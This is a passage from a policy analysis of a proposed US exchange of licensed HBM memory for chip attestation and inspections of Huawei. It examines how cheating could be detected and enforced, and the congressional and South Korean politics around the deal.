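Washington could find out fairly quickly whether this schedule is plausible by asking for a few 950DTs to test in a neutral laboratory. If the chips can already sign reports about their identity and firmware, the remaining work is small. If they can't, Huawei would have to add attestation through firmware, as Dhar and colleagues did with the 910A, or wait for the 960.

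Trustworthy reports of workload size would probably come too late. Even if engineers began work on a secure processor in January 2027 and met Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate, they would finish just as the offer was losing its value. American negotiators could ask Huawei to leave room for the processor on circuit boards it builds in 2028, but Huawei would then have to install it after Washington had lost most of its leverage. In the short term, Washington should therefore expect a reasonably reliable count of the chips that use licensed memory, but very little information about the AI models that Chinese companies train on them.

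## Whether the exchange could be enforced

An accurate count of attested chips is useful to US officials only if they can compare it with the amount of memory they licensed and respond when the numbers don't match. They would also need to know how many other chips Huawei was making and have support from Congress and the memory makers.

### Matching stacks to chips

The memory makers would know how many stacks they shipped, and Huawei would declare how many chips it finished. Suppose the United States licensed 4 million stacks a year for Ascend 950DTs, which hold four each. Huawei could then start 1 million packages. Some would fail, and only Huawei would know how many. If it reported that 80 percent worked but actually achieved 90 percent, it would declare 800,000 chips and keep 100,000 more:

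undeclared chips = packages started × (true yield − reported yield)

Each percentage point of misreported yield would hide 10,000 chips, so misreporting it by ten points would hide 100,000. Those chips would provide about 50,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Huawei could honestly make from a quota of 500,000 stacks. Inspectors also have no reliable yield figure to check Huawei's report against. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80 percent, and AI Frontiers assumes 70 percent.

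If Huawei had to hand over every package it reported as failed, it would owe inspectors 200,000 in this example but would have only 100,000, so it would need to fake the rest. CXMT's low yields would supply plenty of dead stacks to put in the fakes. Inspectors could catch this by cutting open a random sample and checking whether the memory dies came from the licensed supplier. If half the packages were fake, a sample of ten would have a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one fake. A sample of 200 would have a 99 percent chance if Huawei had faked 5,000 packages, but only a 39 percent chance if it had faked 500.

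Huawei could also cheat by declaring chips that didn't exist and putting their memory into undeclared ones. Visits to data centers would expose this fairly easily. If 100,000 of the 800,000 declared chips were fictitious, a random sample of 30 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors need a list of the serial numbers that should be in a building before they arrive. They also recommend that inspectors check the identities of the people who meet them. In the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, one defendant posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm.

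Some error would remain. BIS's existing exception for HBM allows a discrepancy of 1 percent, which here would be 40,000 stacks. At a 90 percent yield, that is enough for 9,000 working chips, which could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 32 days. Chips also break in use. At 0.45 percent a year, the rate Avellar and Grunewald cite for a group of Nvidia GPUs, about 3,600 of the 800,000 chips would fail annually, and Huawei's customers would need to hand those over too.

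Stacks not yet built into finished chips would leave a bigger gap in the count. If a stack typically spent three months in Huawei's warehouses and packaging plants, 1 million of each year's 4 million stacks would be there at any time, and inspectors could not yet match them to chips. They would have to count the stored stacks as well as the finished chips.

BIS is poorly equipped to do all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald say its budget is small and its technology outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. They suggest using private auditors, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

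### Chinese HBM in undeclared chips

Even if every unit of licensed memory were matched to a declared chip, Huawei could still put Chinese-made HBM into undeclared chips. The share of its new compute that outsiders could check would therefore depend on the ratio of licensed to Chinese-made HBM.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, equivalent to about 121,000 H100s. A quota of 4 million stacks would add 404,000 H100-equivalents at an 80 percent yield, so attested chips would provide 77 percent of the combined total. By 2028, Chinese HBM alone could support around 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and chips made with the same quota would provide only 29 percent of the total.

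Coverage is even lower if the total includes Huawei's other chips. In the table, "all other Ascends" in 2026 means the full 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects without a license. For 2028 it means the chips with Chinese HBM plus those with slower memory, whose number is only assumed to be the same as in 2026.

| Licensed stacks per year | 2026, compared with chips using Chinese HBM | 2026, compared with all other Ascends | 2028, compared with chips using Chinese HBM | 2028, compared with all other Ascends |
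|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 29% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 4 million | 77% | 31% | 29% | 23% |
| 20 million | 94% | 70% | 67% | 59% |

These are shares of Huawei's production in one year. Including chips from earlier years, Nvidia chips in China and chips from other Chinese designers would lower them. But if the Ascend 960 gets twice as much compute from each stack, a quota of 4 million stacks would cover 45 percent of the 2028 total in the fourth column instead of 29 percent.

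Keeping coverage at 77 percent in 2028 would take about 33 million stacks a year, more than Huawei is likely to have logic dies for. It would also be a strange goal, because a larger quota raises the percentage by adding attested chips without removing any undeclared ones. In 2026 the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM could perform 10^25 operations in about 29 hours. By 2028 one year's production of such chips could do it in under four hours. No quota in the table would let Washington rule out a secret training run of that size.

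Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring Huawei to attest some chips with Chinese memory too. For example, in return for 4 million stacks, Huawei might have to show inspectors 1.04 million attested chips, a total that includes the 240,000 it could make without those stacks. Inspectors would only need to count the chips they were shown, without searching for hidden ones. But Washington would need a good estimate of CXMT's output to set the number. If American officials assumed that 25 percent of CXMT's HBM worked and the true figure was 40 percent, Huawei could meet the requirement and still have Chinese memory for another 144,000 chips.

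The more complete solution is to track every chip from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks chips through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and halts production at any plant that inspectors can't track. Once such a system works, governments need to search for hidden chips only at the start, because no new chips can go untracked. Under the HBM exchange, they would have to keep searching, since Huawei could make more undeclared chips every year. Searching is also the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, although the catalog isn't meant to be complete.

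Scher and Thiergart likewise prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centers, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. Tracking chips in China would mean putting inspectors at SMIC and at any other plant making logic dies for Huawei. Beijing would give them access to its whole AI chip industry in return for memory that covers part of its needs for a few years.

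### Whether stopping supply is a real threat

If Huawei cheated, Washington's obvious response would be to stop deliveries. Based on the percentages in the table, losing a quota of 4 million stacks would cut Huawei's yearly output by 31 percent in 2026 but only 23 percent in 2028.

Chips already in use would keep running. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 98 percent of them would still work after five years, though they would be increasingly outdated.

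Stockpiling would weaken the threat further, but a quota would prevent a rush like the one before the 2024 deadline, since no company could ship more than its license allowed. BIS can also suspend a license without notice under its regulations, so it would not have to announce a deadline.

But Huawei could build a stockpile less visibly by using licensed stacks in current chips and saving its Chinese ones. Inspectors matching licensed stacks to chips would see nothing wrong. Huawei apparently saved part of its older stockpile this way in 2025, by using smuggled memory. A full year of Chinese HBM production at the 2026 rate would be about 1.2 million stacks, enough to replace the annual quota of 4 million stacks for less than four months. By 2028, a year's production would be nearly 10 million stacks of the same size, enough to replace the quota for about two and a half years. Saving that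 much would delay most of the chips Huawei could have made, so it would probably save only part of it.

If the whole year's quota arrived at once, Huawei could break the agreement and keep memory for 800,000 working chips. Delivering the quota in installments would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. Suppose Huawei needed three months to turn stacks into chips and inspectors needed another month to check them. To keep its packaging plants running, Huawei would have to receive new stacks throughout those four months. Even with weekly deliveries, about 1.3 million stacks, enough for roughly 270,000 chips, would then be unverified at any time.

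Washington could lower that figure by refusing to release a batch until inspectors had cleared the one before. With batches of 1 million stacks, it would never risk more than 1 million at once. But Huawei would get a batch every four months, or only 3 million stacks a year, and its plants would stand idle between batches unless it had Chinese memory to use. This might be acceptable at the start of an agreement. Later, faster inspections would help both sides more than smaller batches.

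### How the three forms of the offer hold up

The three forms of the offer differ mainly in how well outsiders could count the memory and how much Huawei would keep if Washington cut off the supply. The figures assume 4 million stacks a year, except under the cap, which does not limit quantity.

| Form | Matching stacks to chips | What Huawei would keep after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cap by generation | Not part of the deal | All finished chips and any stockpile |
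| Quota per attested chip | Possible, with errors from yield and unfinished chips | Finished chips and up to about 1.3 million unverified stacks |
| Packaging abroad | Fairly exact, because inspectors see the failures | Finished chips |

A cap by generation would be almost impossible to enforce as an exchange. Huawei could buy several years' worth of HBM2E or HBM3 at once, as Chinese companies did in 2024, and then stop cooperating.

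Packaging abroad would largely solve the yield problem, because inspectors would count the HBM stacks going in, the chips coming out and the failures. But none of the three forms would stop Huawei from secretly packaging Chinese HBM at home.

### What the Commerce Department can do alone

The executive branch could probably start the exchange without a new law, unless Congress first passes one that blocks it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and BIS writes the detailed rules. The presumption of denial for HBM is one of those rules, so BIS could replace it, as it did with the presumption for Nvidia's H200.

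The H200 rule is also a precedent for putting conditions on buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese buyers must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. BIS could similarly write an inspection requirement into HBM licenses. Another H200 condition would be harder to meet for HBM. Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that exporters must certify that their sales to China won't cause a shortage in the American market. A memory maker could hardly certify that about HBM while its American customers wanted more than it could supply.

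A trade for governance features would avoid one legal problem with the H200 sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the 2018 act forbids charging a fee "in connection with" an export license application. The government collects its 25 percent on H200s as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. It is debatable whether this tariff is a prohibited fee in another form, and no court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees. A feature on a Huawei chip is not a payment to the US government, so the ban should not apply, although billing Samsung for inspections might raise the same question.

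### The H20 revenue deal

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licenses. The Congressional Research Service notes that commentators immediately asked whether this violated the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. The administration still announced a similar arrangement for the H200 four months later, at 25 percent.

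The H20 deal is good evidence that this administration will trade a security control for something else it wants, but much weaker evidence that the HBM exchange would work. Nvidia made the concession, and it is an American company that wanted the sales and has to obey American law. It agreed to pay money, which accountants can count. Beijing promised nothing, and no Chinese company had to change a product or admit an inspector. The deal therefore didn't test whether China would accept verification, whether anyone could detect cheating or whether Washington would stop sales in response.

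The H200 rule could have tested some of this, because it puts conditions on Chinese buyers. But few chips reached China, and Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200s there, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon take away much of the Commerce Department's freedom to act alone. Lawfare reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite criticism from the White House's AI czar. That version would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips, much as it can block arms sales. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got his own version into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

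The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is mainly about processors, but it appears to cover memory too. The version that Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced in April applies to any data center product classified under 3A090, and HBM is classified under 3A090.c. If the final law keeps that wording, BIS would have to send each proposed HBM license to two congressional committees and wait at least 30 days before issuing it.

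BIS would also have to certify several things to those committees:

- The license has verifiable and enforceable mechanisms to ensure that the buyer doesn't support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and the government has no information that it does.
- The sale won't reduce the availability of AI chips to Americans, or of major components such as HBM.
- The sale won't harm the American lead in total installed processing power.

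The last of these requirements might be possible to meet, since Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The availability requirement would be very difficult to meet during a memory shortage, and the military requirement looks close to impossible for Huawei. An identity feature would show that a chip exists, but not who uses it.

The bill's April text would most restrict overseas packaging, which is the most enforceable form of the exchange. It would require BIS to deny every license to send China a data center processor that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, and has a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The Ascend 950DT is a 2026 product with a total processing performance of about 8,000. If US rules treated a 950DT packaged abroad like any other controlled processor, Huawei could never bring it into China. The ban would not cover the older 910C, but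 that chip uses HBM2E, the memory Huawei needs least. The ban also applies only to products with processing units, so it would leave a narrow path for exporting loose stacks, a riskier form of the exchange.

Even licensing would be unavailable at first. The April text cancels existing licenses and requires BIS to deny all new ones until two weeks after the administration gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for that strategy.

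It has no special procedure for Congress to block a license. Lawmakers who objected would have to pass a law during the waiting period, and the president could veto it. The final version may be stronger. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the act would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for some advanced chips and would ban sales of the most powerful ones for at least 18 months.

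### The defense bill and the new Congress

The act's chances look good. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that three chip measures might go into the defense bill. It also reported that lawmakers thought the measures' chances had improved after news of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

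The other two measures would affect the exchange less directly. The Chip Security Act's location checks might help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that chips from American companies faced similar checks. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. If the act covered the Tokyo Electron machines that etch holes for HBM, it could prolong China's shortage and make licensed memory more valuable. Beijing might then ask for the machines instead of the memory.

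Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, which is unlikely to make the exchange easier. Elizabeth Warren, a cosponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee and in line to chair it. She supports all three measures and summed them up in part as "Don't send chips to China." The committee would receive the certifications for HBM licenses.

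Republicans on the committee are also angry. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Scott opened the December 3 hearing with Huang by saying chip smuggling had put national security at risk and continued to do so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear on December 17. An official who proposed selling memory to Huawei in the next few months would have to defend the proposal before the same senators.

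An administration that wanted to try anyway could start with a trial small enough to make the certifications easier to defend, or ask Congress to write an exception for chips under inspection. An exception in law would last beyond one presidency. Chinese negotiators have seen Washington restrict, permit and tax the same Nvidia chip within five months, so they would have good reason to want that assurance.

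### Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and South Korea

A license does not require a company to sell. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited executives at all three memory makers saying that demand exceeded what they could supply, and Samsung and SK Hynix have since sold much of their future output. None of the three currently needs Huawei's business. If they shipped only a fraction of the licensed amount, Huawei would have less reason to cooperate and Washington would have less supply to withhold.

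The Korean companies have a longer-term reason to be interested, because selling to Huawei would take business from CXMT. Samsung probably has the most to gain, since it supplied most of China's stockpile before the controls and would benefit from having a large buyer again if the shortage ends. Micron is less likely to take part. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products, and as an American company it would face the most criticism at home for supplying Huawei.

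Washington would need the memory suppliers to share serial numbers and sales records with inspectors, and to stop shipments at short notice if Huawei cheated. The suppliers would want compensation for canceled orders, or at least the freedom to sell the same stacks elsewhere. Reselling them should be easy during a shortage, but harder once memory is plentiful or if the suppliers had customized the stacks for Huawei.

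South Korea's government has taken no known public position on such a trade. It could welcome new exports and a larger role in an agreement between the United States and China, particularly if the packaging plant were in Korea. But it would also be exposed if the agreement failed, because if Washington ordered a halt to deliveries, a Korean company would be the one refusing to ship to China. Beijing could retaliate against Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, and Seoul might press Washington to overlook small violations to avoid that. American negotiators should therefore agree with Seoul in advance on which violations would stop the shipments.
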